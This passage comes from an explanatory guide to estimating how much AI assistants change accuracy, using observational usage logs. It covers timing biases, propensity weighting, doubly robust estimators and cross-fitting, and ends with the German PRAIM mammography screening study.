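The assistant raises accuracy by 10 percentage points on each type of case. To make the comparison fair, an analyst compares only cases that took equally long. The assisted cases that took more than 10 minutes are all tangled, and operators got 50% of them right. The unassisted cases that took more than 10 minutes are an even mixture of types, and operators got 60% of them right. The assistant therefore appears to lower accuracy by 10 points. No unassisted cases took less than 10 minutes, so the analyst can't check this result against shorter cases.

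Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, express the error as an equation. With the later variable x held fixed, it reads

apparent effect = true effect + γ × (mean of u with the treatment − mean of u without it)

where u is an unrecorded feature and γ is its effect on the result. Here u is whether a case is tangled, which lowers accuracy by 40 points. Among cases over 10 minutes, all the assisted ones and half the unassisted ones are tangled, so the apparent effect is 10 − 40 × (1 − 0.5) = −10. Depending on γ and u, the error can have any size and either sign.

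The choice was as good as random in this example, so the adjustment alone caused the error. Montgomery and colleagues found this mistake in 35 of 75 experimental studies published in leading political science journals between 2012 and 2014. In software engineering, adjusting for hours spent coding carries the same risk, since an assistant may change how long people code.

### When the clock starts

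Operators in the invented log decide whether to use the assistant as soon as they open a case, but many real operators try the case alone first. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases where the assistant has no effect, operators finish 400 within five minutes and get 95% of those right. The other 600 take longer. Operators open the assistant at the five-minute mark on half of these, and they get 70% right with or without it.

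The assisted group then contains 300 cases, of which 70% are right. The unassisted group contains the other 300 long cases and all 400 quick ones, and 84% of these 700 cases (590) are right. A useless assistant appears to lower accuracy by 14 points because only cases that lasted at least five minutes could count as assisted.

Emergency doctors call this resuscitation time bias. *Controlling time-related biases in ECPR observational studies* (Soumagnac, Fanet and colleagues, 2026) discusses ECPR, a treatment for cardiac arrest in which a machine takes over the patient's circulation. Patients whose hearts restart early are never considered for the machine, so they all count as successes for ordinary resuscitation.

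The error can also make the assistant look better than it is. If the 400 quick cases were customers who hung up, and so counted as failures, the unassisted success rate would be 210 of 700, or 30%, and the useless assistant would appear to add 40 percentage points. In medicine this is called immortal time bias. A patient has to survive long enough to receive a treatment, so early deaths are all counted in the untreated group. Hansford, Islam and colleagues describe an analysis that first grouped colon cancer patients by how long their chemotherapy ended up lasting. Shorter treatment seemed much worse, with a hazard ratio (the ratio of the two groups' event rates) of 3.33. When the researchers stopped using later information to form the groups, the ratio was 0.96, which matched a randomised trial, although the interval was wide (0.43 to 2.14).

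In the example, starting the clock at five minutes solves the problem because the quick cases drop out, leaving both groups with 70% right. When operators open the assistant at many different times, the analyst can repeat the comparison minute by minute. For minute six, the analyst takes the cases still open and unassisted, and compares those where the operator now opens the assistant with those where the operator doesn't. Hernán and Robins describe this as a sequence of nested trials. *Survival After Intra-Arrest Transport vs On-Scene Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation in Children* uses a related method, risk-set matching, which pairs a treated patient with one who could still have received the treatment at that moment. With either method, comparable untreated cases may become scarce in the later minutes.

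Another solution, cloning, keeps the quick cases. Hernán, Sauer and colleagues (2016), in *Specifying a target trial prevents immortal time bias*, recommend it when the analyst can't tell at the start of follow-up which strategy a person is following. The analyst enters every case twice, once under the rule "open the assistant at five minutes if the case is still unfinished" and once under the rule "never open it", and removes a copy when the operator breaks its rule. The 400 quick cases break neither rule, so they stay in both groups. Each group loses 300 of the 600 long cases, so the remaining 300 get a weight of two. Both groups then have 380 + 420 = 800 right decisions out of 1,000, so the difference is zero. The doubling assumes that the choice at five minutes was random. In a real log, the weights would have to account for everything recorded about the case up to that point.

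### Use and results that the log gets wrong

An operator who pastes a case into a public chatbot leaves no entry in the official assistant's log, and company telemetry does miss some AI use. Let r be the share of supposedly unassisted cases that in fact had AI help, and s the share of supposedly assisted cases that didn't, perhaps because the operator opened the assistant by accident. If these mistakes are unrelated to how the cases would turn out, and the outside tool is as good as the official one, then

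measured effect = (1 − r − s) × true effect

If a quarter of the unassisted hard cases were mislabelled, the gain would shrink from 10 points to 7.5. People labelled "unassisted" may also have been using other AI tools. Microsoft's engineers had used AI in their code editors for years, so Murphy-Hill and colleagues warn that their results apply to adding command-line tools to existing AI tools, not to AI in general.

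If the model is updated during the study period, the log may group different versions of the assistant under one name. Since use often grows over time, as it did at the Kenyan clinics, analysts should compare cases from the same weeks and report versions separately where there are enough cases. Changes in access also matter. Murphy-Hill and colleagues ended their study on April 29, 2026, shortly before an announcement that most engineers would lose Claude Code. Had the study continued, engineers forced to switch to Copilot CLI would have looked like voluntary adopters.

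Outcomes need to be recorded equally well for assisted and unassisted work. Hernán and Robins point out that doctors may look harder for breast cancer in women on hormone therapy, and so diagnose more of it even if the therapy has no biological effect. Suppose an organisation audits assisted work closely and finds 90% of the errors in it, but only 50% of those in unassisted work. On hard cases, the true error rates of 30% with the assistant and 40% without it would be recorded as 27% and 20%, and the assistant would seem to cause errors. Sometimes the data for one group are missing altogether, as in a mammography programme that logged reading times only for readings supported by AI. Checking a random sample from both groups, with reviewers who don't know which work was assisted, avoids the problem for accuracy, but nobody can recover reading times that the software never stored.

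### Spillover to unassisted cases

An assistant can also change how operators handle cases without it, because they may learn from it or lose practice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who performed 1,443 colonoscopies without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these procedures in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards. If they had found adenomas in 28.4% of AI-assisted procedures in those later months, comparing assisted with unassisted procedures from the same months would have suggested that AI raised the detection rate by 6 percentage points, even though the assisted rate was no higher than the rate before AI was introduced.

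Seasonal changes or a different mix of patients could also explain the Polish result. A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 doctors before, during and after a period of using one version of the AI software. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before this period and 27.2% after. The trial doesn't rule out a modest loss of skill, and the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish centres still used it routinely.

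Spillover also occurs between colleagues. At Microsoft, engineers were much more likely to try Copilot CLI if people under the same senior manager already used it, although Murphy-Hill and colleagues can't tell whether this reflects influence or the tendency of similar people to work together. An engineer who never opens the tool may still use scripts that a colleague wrote with it, or spend time reviewing the colleague's extra code. Where this matters, comparing whole teams, or the same work before and after the rollout, may be more informative than comparing colleagues in the same week.

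### The columns to ask for

| Column | What it buys |
|---|---|
| Case, operator and team identifiers | A reliable join between systems, standard errors that allow for repeated cases, and a check for spillover within teams |
| Access to the assistant when the case opened | A comparison limited to cases that could have gone either way |
| Case features and operator workload at opening | Adjustment that the assistant can't have distorted |
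| Times when the case opened, the assistant opened, output appeared and the case closed | A correct starting time and a free choice between definitions of use |
| Model version and settings | Separate estimates for what are really different assistants |
| Other AI tools used on the case | Fewer assisted cases in the unassisted group |
| The operator's previous assisted cases | A test of whether unassisted work changes with exposure |
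| Reason for using the assistant, or for not using it | A list of the considerations that the other columns miss |
| Confidence before use | Adjustment for much of what the operator noticed and the difficulty label leaves out |
| Initial decision, before any output appears | The share of decisions that changed, and a check on whether the two groups were alike |
| Final decision, its result, and who checked it and why | An outcome measured the same way in both groups |

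Organisations need to collect the reason, the confidence rating and the initial decision for unassisted cases too. If the reason is recorded only when someone opens the assistant, it is missing for the unassisted cases, and the analyst can't adjust for it. Soumagnac and colleagues found the same gap in cardiac arrest registries, which rarely record decisions to withhold the machine.

The initial decision is probably the most valuable of the three. If operators' first answers were right on 60% of unassisted hard cases but only 50% of assisted ones, the two sets of cases differed, and the gain on the assisted ones would be closer to 20 points than to 10. But a first answer may be worse than the one an operator would have given alone, because people who expect help may not try as hard.

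Asking these questions can also change how operators work. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025) analyses the trade-off between asking questions before a treatment, which may alter how people respond to it, and asking them afterwards, when the answers may reflect its effects. It cites evidence that some priming effects last for weeks. An organisation could therefore put the questions to a random half of its operators, rather than to a random half of each operator's cases, and compare the two groups to see whether being asked changes how they work.

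## Weighting cases by the probability of use, and adding an outcome model

With a single label for difficulty, an analyst can adjust the invented log by hand. The analyst compares assisted with unassisted cases at each difficulty and averages the differences. A real log has many more columns. Twenty yes/no columns allow more than a million combinations, so in a log of 10,000 cases most combinations would be empty, and many of the rest would hold only assisted or only unassisted cases. Analysts can instead model how likely operators were to use the assistant, how likely decisions were to be right, or both.

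### Estimating the probability of use

The propensity score e(X) replaces all the logged features with one number per case. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983) proved in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies for causal effects* that, among cases with the same score, those features have the same distribution in the assisted and unassisted groups.

Suppose a log holds 1,000 routine night-shift cases and 500 hard cases from one small office, and operators use the assistant on 30% of each type. The assisted group then contains 300 night-shift and 150 office cases, and the unassisted group contains 700 and 350. Night-shift cases outnumber office cases two to one in both groups, so an analyst can pool the two types and still compare similar groups, provided there is no hidden selection.

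In a randomised trial the experimenter sets the propensity score and so knows it. In a log the analyst has to estimate it, usually with logistic regression:

log[ e(X) / (1 − e(X)) ] = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The invented log has one feature, which is 1 for hard cases and 0 for routine ones. Fitting the model gives a = −1.39 and b₁ = 2.23, so routine cases score 20% and hard ones 70%. These scores equal the share of cases in each group on which operators used the assistant.

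Every column in the model must date from before the operator's choice. Columns that predict results are worth including even if they barely predict use, because they make the estimate more precise. The model should leave out columns that predict use but don't affect results. *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting* (Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky, 2014) recommends a rich model over a simple one. For example, operators may take hard cases to the assistant mainly when the queue is long. A model that adds up separate effects of difficulty and queue length could miss this and give hard cases on quiet days the wrong probability of use.

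A simple check is to sort the cases by estimated probability of use, divide them into ten equal groups, and compare each group's average estimate with the share of its cases in which operators used the assistant. If the average estimate for a group is 30% but operators used the assistant on 45% of its cases, the weights for that group will be wrong.

A model that predicted every choice perfectly would give each case a score of 0 or 1, which would leave no comparable cases in the other group. The goal is therefore not to predict use as accurately as possible.

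### Inverse propensity weighting

Inverse propensity weighting (IPW) counts each case as many times as needed to make up for similar cases where the operator chose differently. With n cases in the log, the estimated success rates if operators always or never used the assistant are

μ̂₁ = (1/n) Σ AᵢYᵢ / e(Xᵢ)

μ̂₀ = (1/n) Σ (1 − Aᵢ)Yᵢ / (1 − e(Xᵢ))

| Cases | Number | Weight | Cases represented | Right decisions | Right decisions after weighting |
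|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted, routine | 1,200 | 1/0.2 = 5 | 6,000 | 1,104 | 5,520 |
| Assisted, hard | 2,800 | 1/0.7 = 1.43 | 4,000 | 1,960 | 2,800 |
| Unassisted, routine | 4,800 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | 6,000 | 4,320 | 5,400 |
| Unassisted, hard | 1,200 | 1/0.3 = 3.33 | 4,000 | 720 | 2,400 |

After weighting, each group represents all 6,000 routine and 4,000 hard cases. The assisted group has 8,320 right decisions out of 10,000, or 83.2%, and the unassisted group has 7,800, or 78.0%. The difference is +5.2 percentage points, the same as the adjustment by hand gave.

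The weighting method comes from survey sampling, where Horvitz and Thompson proposed it in 1952. A survey designer chooses the sampling probabilities and can avoid very small ones, but operators have no reason to avoid them when deciding whether to use an assistant.

Most analysts divide by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

μ̂₁ = Σ [AᵢYᵢ / e(Xᵢ)] / Σ [Aᵢ / e(Xᵢ)]

and likewise for μ̂₀. This makes no difference in the invented log because each group's weights already add up to 10,000. It matters when the scores are wrong. If a bad model gave routine cases a score of 10% instead of 20%, the assisted routine cases would get weights of 10, and the original formula would put the success rate with the assistant at 138.4%. The normalised formula would give 86.5%, which is still wrong but at least possible.

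Weighting by estimated probabilities of use can work better than weighting by the true ones. Suppose the true probability for routine cases was 20%, but by chance operators used the assistant on 22% of the 6,000 routine cases, or 1,320. Weighting each of these by 5, the inverse of 20%, would make them stand for 6,600 routine cases. Weighting by the inverse of the observed 22% makes them stand for the correct 6,000.

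### Extreme weights

If operators had used the assistant on 98% of hard cases instead of 70%, with the same success rates, only 80 hard cases would be unassisted, and each would get a weight of 50. Four more wrong decisions among those 80 would raise the estimated uplift by 2 points. The standard error would be about 2.3 points, compared with 0.85 in the original log. Small errors in the propensity model would also matter more, because estimating the probability of use at 99% instead of 98% would double the weight of an unassisted case.

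Capping the weights is a common response, but it can bring back much of the confounding that the weights were meant to remove. With a cap of 10, the 80 unassisted hard cases would count as 800 cases instead of 4,000, so hard cases would make up 12% of the weighted unassisted group but 40% of the weighted assisted group. The estimated success rate without the assistant would rise from 78.0% to 86.5%, and the estimated uplift would fall from +5.2 points to −3.3.

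Trimming, which drops cases with extreme scores from both groups, avoids this imbalance but changes which cases the estimate covers. A common rule keeps only cases with scores between 0.1 and 0.9. In the altered log, this rule would remove every hard case, and the estimate would be 2 points, which is correct for routine cases but doesn't apply to hard ones. With limits of 0.01 and 0.99, the analyst would keep every case and get an estimate of 5.2 points. Li and colleagues note that there is little theory to guide the choice of cutoff, and cite an example in which a cutoff of 0.1 removed 90% of the sample.

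"Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting" (Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky, 2018) proposes overlap weights, which weight each case by the probability of the choice the operator didn't make. If e(X) is the probability that an operator uses the assistant on a case with characteristics X, an assisted case gets weight 1 − e(X) and an unassisted case gets e(X), so no weight can exceed one. The difference between the two groups' weighted mean outcomes estimates the average treatment effect in the overlap population (ATO). If outcomes vary equally in both groups, this estimate has the smallest large-sample variance of any in the paper's class of weighted average effects. When e(X) is estimated by logistic regression, the weighted groups have exactly the same mean on every variable in the model.

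Li and colleagues put all these schemes into one formula. The analyst chooses a function h(X) for how much each kind of case should count, then gives assisted cases a weight of h(X)/e(X) and unassisted cases a weight of h(X)/(1 − e(X)). Any choice of h gives the two groups the same mix of cases, and h determines what that mix is.

| Population | Weight if assisted | Weight if unassisted | Effect in the invented log | Effect if operators had used the assistant on 98% of hard cases |
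|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases (ATE) | 1/e | 1/(1 − e) | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Assisted cases (ATT) | 1 | e/(1 − e) | 7.6 | 8.1 |
| Scores between 0.1 and 0.9 | 1/e, or 0 outside the range | 1/(1 − e), or 0 outside the range | 5.2 | 2.0 |
| Overlap-weighted (ATO) | 1 − e | e | 5.7 | 2.6 |

The figures in the last column differ only because they describe different populations. An analyst who switches to overlap weights because the IPW weights look too large should therefore report the new population along with the new estimate. In *Simulation-based selection of a propensity-score weighting approach*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2024) compared several schemes by simulation and chose overlap weights for a mammography study.

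### Checking the weights before looking at the results

Weighting is meant to make the groups alike, and an analyst can check directly whether it does. In the invented log, hard cases make up 70% of the assisted group and 20% of the unassisted group before weighting, and 40% of both afterward.

With more columns, analysts usually divide the difference in weighted means by the column's standard deviation, which puts columns such as queue length and operator experience on the same scale. Many accept a difference below 0.1 by convention. Groups with equal means can still differ in other ways. If operators use the assistant when the queue is either very short or very long, the two groups may have the same average queue length but different spreads. The analyst should also compare whole distributions for the columns that matter most, and check combinations such as hard cases on busy days.

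An analyst can revise the propensity model until the groups match without looking at the outcomes. Because the analyst doesn't know how each version would change the estimate, they can't pick the one that gives the answer they prefer.

The effective sample size shows how much precision the weights cost:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted cases that would give about the same precision. In the invented log, it is 2,800 for the 4,000 assisted cases and 4,800 for the 6,000 unassisted cases. In the altered log, IPW reduces it to 482 for the 4,880 unassisted cases. With overlap weights, it is about 4,000 for the same cases, because the 80 hard ones no longer dominate.

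Effective sample size doesn't account for cases that share an operator. If each operator handled m cases, and the contributions of any two of them to the estimate have correlation ρ, the variance is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for unrelated cases. Suppose 50 operators handled 200 cases each in the invented log, and ρ is only 0.02, perhaps because the assistant helps some operators more than others. The variance is then about five times as large, so the standard error rises from 0.85 to 1.9 points and the 95% confidence interval widens from 3.5–6.9 to 1.5–8.9.

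An analyst can get the right standard error without estimating ρ. One way is to draw 50 operators at random with replacement, keep all of each operator's cases, refit the propensity model and recalculate the effect. After a thousand repetitions, the standard deviation of the estimates is the standard error clustered by operator. This standard error is unreliable with only a handful of operators, however many cases they handled.

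### Adding an outcome model

An outcome model predicts the result of a case from its logged features and whether the operator used the assistant. Let Q₁(X) be the predicted success rate with the assistant and Q₀(X) the rate without it. The analyst predicts both for every case in the log, subtracts Q₀(X) from Q₁(X), and averages the differences. In the invented log, this is the same calculation as the adjustment by hand, and it gives +5.2 points.

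Outcome regression avoids extreme weights, but it can hide a lack of data. If operators used the assistant for every hard case in one office, the model would still estimate the success rate of those cases without the assistant, based on the pattern in other offices. Tan (2007), in *Comment*, points out that outcome regression extrapolates this way implicitly, whereas large weights are an explicit sign of uncertainty.

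Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) combines the two models. The lecture notes *Doubly Robust Estimation* give the formulas in this form:

μ̂₁ = (1/n) Σ { Q₁(Xᵢ) + Aᵢ[Yᵢ − Q₁(Xᵢ)] / e(Xᵢ) }

μ̂₀ = (1/n) Σ { Q₀(Xᵢ) + (1 − Aᵢ)[Yᵢ − Q₀(Xᵢ)] / (1 − e(Xᵢ)) }

The estimator starts with the outcome model's prediction for every case. Where the log holds the actual result, it adds the prediction error, weighted to represent all similar cases. Bang and Robins (2005), in *Doubly Robust Estimation in Missing Data and Causal Inference Models*, trace the estimator to a 1994 paper by Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao. Survey statisticians had published a version in 1976 for surveys with known sampling probabilities.

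AIPW is doubly robust, meaning it gives the right answer in large samples if there is no hidden selection and either the model of use or the outcome model is right.

Suppose the analyst has the right propensity scores but the wrong outcome model, one that leaves out difficulty and predicts 76.6% for every assisted case and 84.0% for every unassisted one.

| Cases | Right decisions | Predicted by the pooled model | Surplus | Surplus after weighting |
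|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted, routine | 1,104 | 919.2 | +184.8 | +924 |
| Assisted, hard | 1,960 | 2,144.8 | −184.8 | −264 |
| Unassisted, routine | 4,320 | 4,032 | +288 | +360 |
| Unassisted, hard | 720 | 1,008 | −288 | −960 |

The surpluses in each group cancel before weighting, because the pooled model is right on average about the cases it was fitted to. After weighting, assisted decisions have a net surplus of 660 out of 10,000, so the correction is +6.6 points and the estimate becomes 76.6 + 6.6 = 83.2%. For unassisted decisions the correction is −6.0 points and the estimate becomes 84.0 − 6.0 = 78.0%, so the difference is again +5.2 points.

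**Wrong propensity scores and the right outcome model.** If the analyst gives every case a score of 0.4, the overall rate of use, but correctly predicts the success rate of each kind of case, prediction errors average zero among assisted routine cases and in each of the other three groups. They still average zero after the wrong weights are applied, so they don't change the estimate of +5.2 from the predictions.

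Suppose both models are wrong, with the pooled outcome model and a score of 0.4 for every case. The surpluses of +184.8 and −184.8 then get the same weight and cancel, as do those of +288 and −288. AIPW gives 76.6 − 84.0 = −7.4, the same as the raw comparison.

Writing ê and Q̂₁ for the fitted models and e and Q₁ for the truth, the error in the estimated success rate with the assistant is, in large samples,

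error = mean of [ (e/ê − 1) × (Q₁ − Q̂₁) ]

Each case's error is a product, so it is zero if either model is right about that case, and usually small if both are nearly right. Suppose the propensity model gives routine cases a score of 22% when the true figure is 20%, and the outcome model predicts 3 points too low for them. AIPW's error on routine cases is (0.20/0.22 − 1) × 3, or about −0.3 points. The outcome model alone would be off by 3 points, and unnormalised IPW by more than 8.

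Bang and Robins tested this in simulations with 500 cases and a true treatment effect of 2. When one model was wrong, the doubly robust estimate was off by at most 0.09 on average. When both were wrong, it was off by 0.92, compared with 0.86 for IPW using the same wrong propensity model and 1.56 for the wrong outcome regression.

They also suggest calculating the outcome model, IPW and AIPW estimates and comparing them. If the AIPW estimate differs from the outcome model's by more than chance would explain, the outcome model is probably wrong, and if it differs that much from the IPW estimate, the propensity model probably is. In the demonstration with the pooled outcome model, the outcome model alone gives −7.4 while AIPW and IPW give +5.2, so the analyst would suspect the outcome model. But when both models ignore difficulty, all three methods give −7.4. Agreement among the estimates is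 therefore weak evidence that they are right, particularly if the analyst built both models from the same short list of columns.

### Flexible models and cross-fitting

Logistic and linear regressions include only the combinations of columns that the analyst specifies. Machine learning methods such as random forests, boosted trees and neural networks can find other combinations, and can use text such as the description of a case. But they introduce two problems, which Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025) call regularisation bias and overfitting bias in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*.

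Regularisation means simplifying a model so that it fits less of the noise in the data. It tends to improve predictions, but it can pull estimated propensity scores towards the average. In IPW, this error directly affects the estimated effect, which is why Ahrens and colleagues advise against combining IPW with generic machine learning. In AIPW, it affects the estimate only when multiplied by an error in the outcome model, so small errors have little effect, a property called Neyman orthogonality.

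Overfitting can distort the estimates when a model makes predictions for the same cases it was fitted to. In the extreme case, the outcome model exactly predicts the result of every case used to fit it. Its prediction errors on those cases are all zero, so the AIPW correction is zero too, however bad the model's predictions are for other cases. A propensity model that exactly predicts every choice gives a score of 1 to each assisted case and 0 to each unassisted one. All the weights are then 1, and normalised IPW returns the raw gap of −7.4 points.

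Cross-fitting prevents this by never letting a model make predictions for cases it has seen. For a usage log, it could work as follows:

1. Divide the operators at random into five groups, keeping all of an operator's cases together.
2. Fit the propensity model and the outcome model on the cases of four groups.
3. Use them to predict e, Q₁ and Q₀ for the cases of the fifth group.
4. Repeat until every group has had its turn, then put all the predictions into the AIPW formula.

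Splitting by case instead would let a flexible model learn an operator's habits from some cases and use them to predict that operator's other cases. The estimate depends slightly on the random split, so it makes sense to repeat the procedure with several splits and see how much the estimate varies.

*Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (2016) combined orthogonality and cross-fitting into a general method, usually called double machine learning. *Double/Debiased/Neyman Machine Learning of Treatment Effects* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues, 2017) applied it to the average treatment effect (ATE) and the average treatment effect on the treated (ATT) in observational data.

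The method can use models whose errors shrink slowly as data accumulates, because its error formula multiplies the errors of the two models. A standard error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2), where n is the number of independent observations, and the errors of flexible models shrink more slowly than that. But if each model's error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), their product shrinks faster than n^(−1/2) and becomes negligible next to the standard error in a large enough sample. The usual confidence interval is then valid. If a few operators handled all the cases in a log, n is closer to the number of operators than to the number of cases, so a log with millions of rows may still be a small sample.

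It is hard to establish whether a particular method improves quickly enough. Ahrens and colleagues note that many guarantees don't cover software run with its default settings, and that no known method reaches the required rate when the data have many columns with no simple relationship to use or results. They also revisit a study of an online labour market that used the text of job advertisements to estimate how pay affects the time a job takes to fill. Different but equally reasonable learning methods gave estimates far enough apart to change the economic conclusion. Anyone who uses case notes in such an analysis should try several learning methods and report all the estimates.

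### Two slightly wrong models

Bang and Robins recommended doubly robust estimators for routine use because they give an analyst two chances to be nearly right. *Demystifying Double Robustness* (Kang and Schafer, 2007) tested these estimators when both models are somewhat wrong, as is usual. The paper simulated a population whose average outcome was 210, with outcomes missing for about half the people. Estimating that average is the same problem as estimating the success rate if the assistant were used in every case, when outcomes with the assistant are observed only in the cases where it was used.

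Four hidden variables determined both the outcome and the chance of observing it. The analyst saw only distorted versions of them, such as the exponential of a variable instead of the variable itself. Ordinary models fitted to the distorted versions looked fine. In one sample, the outcome regression explained 81% of the variance, and a standard check of the propensity model showed no problems. Each model's predictions had a correlation of about 0.9 with those of the correct model.

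In samples of 1,000, the outcome regression was off by 0.84 on average, with a root mean squared error (RMSE, a measure of typical error that gives large misses extra weight) of 1.72. AIPW was off by 21 on average, with an RMSE of 157. Averaging the observed outcomes without adjustment would have been off by only about 10. A few samples with very large errors account for most of AIPW's RMSE, but it also did worse in ordinary samples, with a median error of 5.3 compared with 1.2 for the regression.

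The product formula helps explain why AIPW did so badly. The factor e/ê − 1 is small when the estimated score is slightly off, but it grows without limit as the estimated score approaches zero. Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007), in *Comment*, reran the simulation and found a sample in which one person's weight should have been 38.7 but was estimated as 17,068. In that sample, AIPW estimated the average as −2,213, when the true value was 210. If the outcome had been yes or no, unnormalised IPW could have estimated the share of yeses at more than 1,700%.

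Robins and colleagues argued that nobody should expect any method to work reliably with weights like these, and that Kang and Schafer's example happened to suit regression. To show this, they reversed the roles of the observed and missing people, so the analyst saw the outcomes that had previously been hidden. The table gives RMSEs from their own runs with 1,000 people and both models wrong.

| Method | Original simulation | Roles reversed |
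|---|---|---|
| Outcome regression | 1.7 | 5.2 |
| Unnormalised IPW | 203.6 | 2.5 |
| Normalised IPW | 11.5 | 4.0 |
| AIPW | 83.9 | 3.4 |
| Outcome regression fitted with IPW weights | 3.3 | 3.1 |

Outcome regression went from best to worst, and unnormalised IPW did the opposite. The method in the last row, which fits the regression with inverse propensity weights and then averages its predictions, is also doubly robust. It was never the best of the five, but it never performed very badly. AIPW's figure of 83.9 in the original set-up is about half of what Kang and Schafer found, because one or two extreme samples largely determine it.

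Ridgeway and McCaffrey (2007), in *Comment*, blamed logistic regression for the extreme weights. They instead estimated the propensity scores with boosted trees, tuned to balance the columns between the groups. With these scores, AIPW's RMSE was about 10% lower than outcome regression's, and about 40% lower when the true outcome included an interaction that the regression omitted. Tsiatis and Davidian (2007), in *Comment*, suggested a hybrid that uses only the outcome model where the estimated score is very small and AIPW elsewhere.

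In *Rejoinder*, Kang and Schafer (2007) denied choosing an example to favour regression and said they had expected to show the benefits of using two models. They attributed the regression's success to luck, because it predicted too low for some of the missing people and too high for others, and the errors nearly cancelled. They also objected that Ridgeway and McCaffrey had allowed a flexible propensity model but not a flexible outcome model. Adding the one missing interaction, which was plainly visible in the data, removed nearly all of the regression's bias. Kang and Schafer concluded that regression and doubly robust methods can both work if analysts apply them carefully, while Robins and colleagues advised against relying on any single estimator when the weights vary this much.

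This dispute is a reason to check the weights in a usage log before trusting AIPW. If a few cases have weights in the hundreds, combining two models won't make the estimate reliable, and the analyst should narrow the population or improve the propensity model. Plotting the outcome model's errors against the propensity scores also helps, because it shows whether the predictions are wrong for the cases with the largest weights. Robins and colleagues also suggest fitting several versions of each model and reporting the estimate for every pair. If most of those estimates lie between 4 and 6 points, they are more convincing than a single estimate of 5.2, though all the versions could still share an error.

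### The assumption both models share

Hidden selection occurs when something outside the logged features X affected both whether operators used the assistant and whether their decisions were right. The propensity model estimates how often operators used the assistant on cases with given X, and the outcome model estimates how often decisions on such cases were right, so both models leave that factor out. The estimated effect can then be wrong even if the propensity model is exactly right about the logged features. Rosenbaum and Rubin noted in 1983 that the recorded features may not include everything used to assign treatment, and Kang and Schafer call the assumption of no hidden selection unrealistic in many applications.

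If operators had worked alone on the hard cases they felt sure of, and would have got only 50% of the other hard cases right without help, the true ATT would be 14.6 points. But the log would contain the same counts. The weighted groups would still match on difficulty, the outcome model's errors would still average zero for each kind of case, and IPW, outcome regression and AIPW would all give an ATT of 7.6 points. A more flexible model or a larger log would make this estimate more precise but would not correct its bias.

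## A real deployment: radiologists who chose when to read mammograms with AI

From July 2021 to February 2023, radiologists at 12 German breast-screening sites could decide for each examination whether to read it with AI. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, estimated the AI's effect from the records of 461,818 women and 119 radiologists. They concluded that AI raised the rate of detected cancers by 17.6% without increasing the number of women recalled for further tests. Before adjustment, the gain in detection was smaller and there was a clear rise in recalls. The conclusion of the study, known as PRAIM, therefore depends heavily on how the team adjusted for the radiologists' choices.

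### How radiologists used the AI

Germany invites women aged 50 to 69 to a screening mammogram every two years. Two radiologists read the images independently, and sometimes a third supervises. If at least one of them finds the images suspicious, the readers and a head radiologist hold a consensus conference and decide whether to recall the woman.

The AI was part of Vara MG, a mammogram viewer made by the Berlin company Vara. It classified 56.7% of examinations as very unlikely to show cancer and tagged them "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it had a "safety net". The radiologist first read such an examination without help. If she called it unsuspicious, an alert marked the suspicious region and prompted her to reconsider. The remaining 42% or so got neither a tag nor an alert.

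The software scored every woman's images, but radiologists got its support only if they used Vara's viewer instead of their usual one. The two radiologists reading an examination chose their viewers separately. Eisemann and colleagues put an examination in the AI group if at least one of the two submitted the report through Vara's viewer. This gave 260,739 examinations with AI and 201,079 without.

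In 59% of the AI group, only one of the two readers had used the AI. The study therefore estimates the average effect of having at least one reader use the AI, across this mix of one-reader and two-reader use. The effect may differ at a site where both readers always use it. The product also received ten software updates and three AI model updates during the study.

### Why some radiologists switched software

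During data collection, the team learned from feedback sessions that some radiologists chose their software according to the AI's tag. They read the examinations tagged "normal" in Vara's viewer, which had a separate tab for reading them quickly, and then switched to their usual software for the rest.

They had practical reasons. A radiologist who finds something suspicious marks it on the images for the consensus conference, and marks made in one viewer didn't display properly in another. Using the same software as colleagues avoided this problem. Vara's viewer also lacked synchronized zoom until partway through the study. This feature enlarges all four images of an examination together, which helps with suspicious cases.

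As a result, 59.4% of examinations in the AI group were tagged "normal", compared with 53.3% in the control group. Radiologists found only 45 cancers among all 262,055 tagged examinations, so the AI group had fewer cancers to find. In the invented log, operators used the assistant for hard cases, whereas these radiologists used AI for easy ones. Both patterns bias the raw comparison against the assistant, in PRAIM because the outcome is the number of cancers found and easy cases contain almost none.

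Because radiologists could switch viewers, the AI may also have influenced readings counted as "without AI." A radiologist who left Vara's viewer after looking at its worklist knew that the AI had not cleared the remaining examinations. If she therefore read them more carefully, detection in the control group would be higher than at a site without AI, and the study would underestimate the AI's benefit. Eisemann and colleagues' public data set records whether anyone submitted a report through the AI viewer, but not whether a reader in the control group had seen the worklist.

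### Choosing a new analysis by simulation

The original analysis plan did not account for any of this, so Eisemann and colleagues used simulated data to find a better method. They set up five scenarios that differed in how strongly the tag influenced the choice of viewer, and generated 1,000 data sets for each. They then applied four methods to estimate the ratio of detection rates with and without AI.

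| Method | Performance in the simulation |
|---|---|
| Regression without adjustment | Clearly biased |
| Inverse propensity weighting (IPW) | Clearly biased |
| IPW after trimming extreme scores | Nearly unbiased, but with wider confidence intervals |
| Overlap weighting | No relevant bias, and the highest power |

Power here means the chance of showing that AI was noninferior, which the team defined as a detection rate with AI at most 10% lower than without it. With overlap weights, power was at least 79.7% in every scenario and 94.6% in the scenario that matched early usage data.

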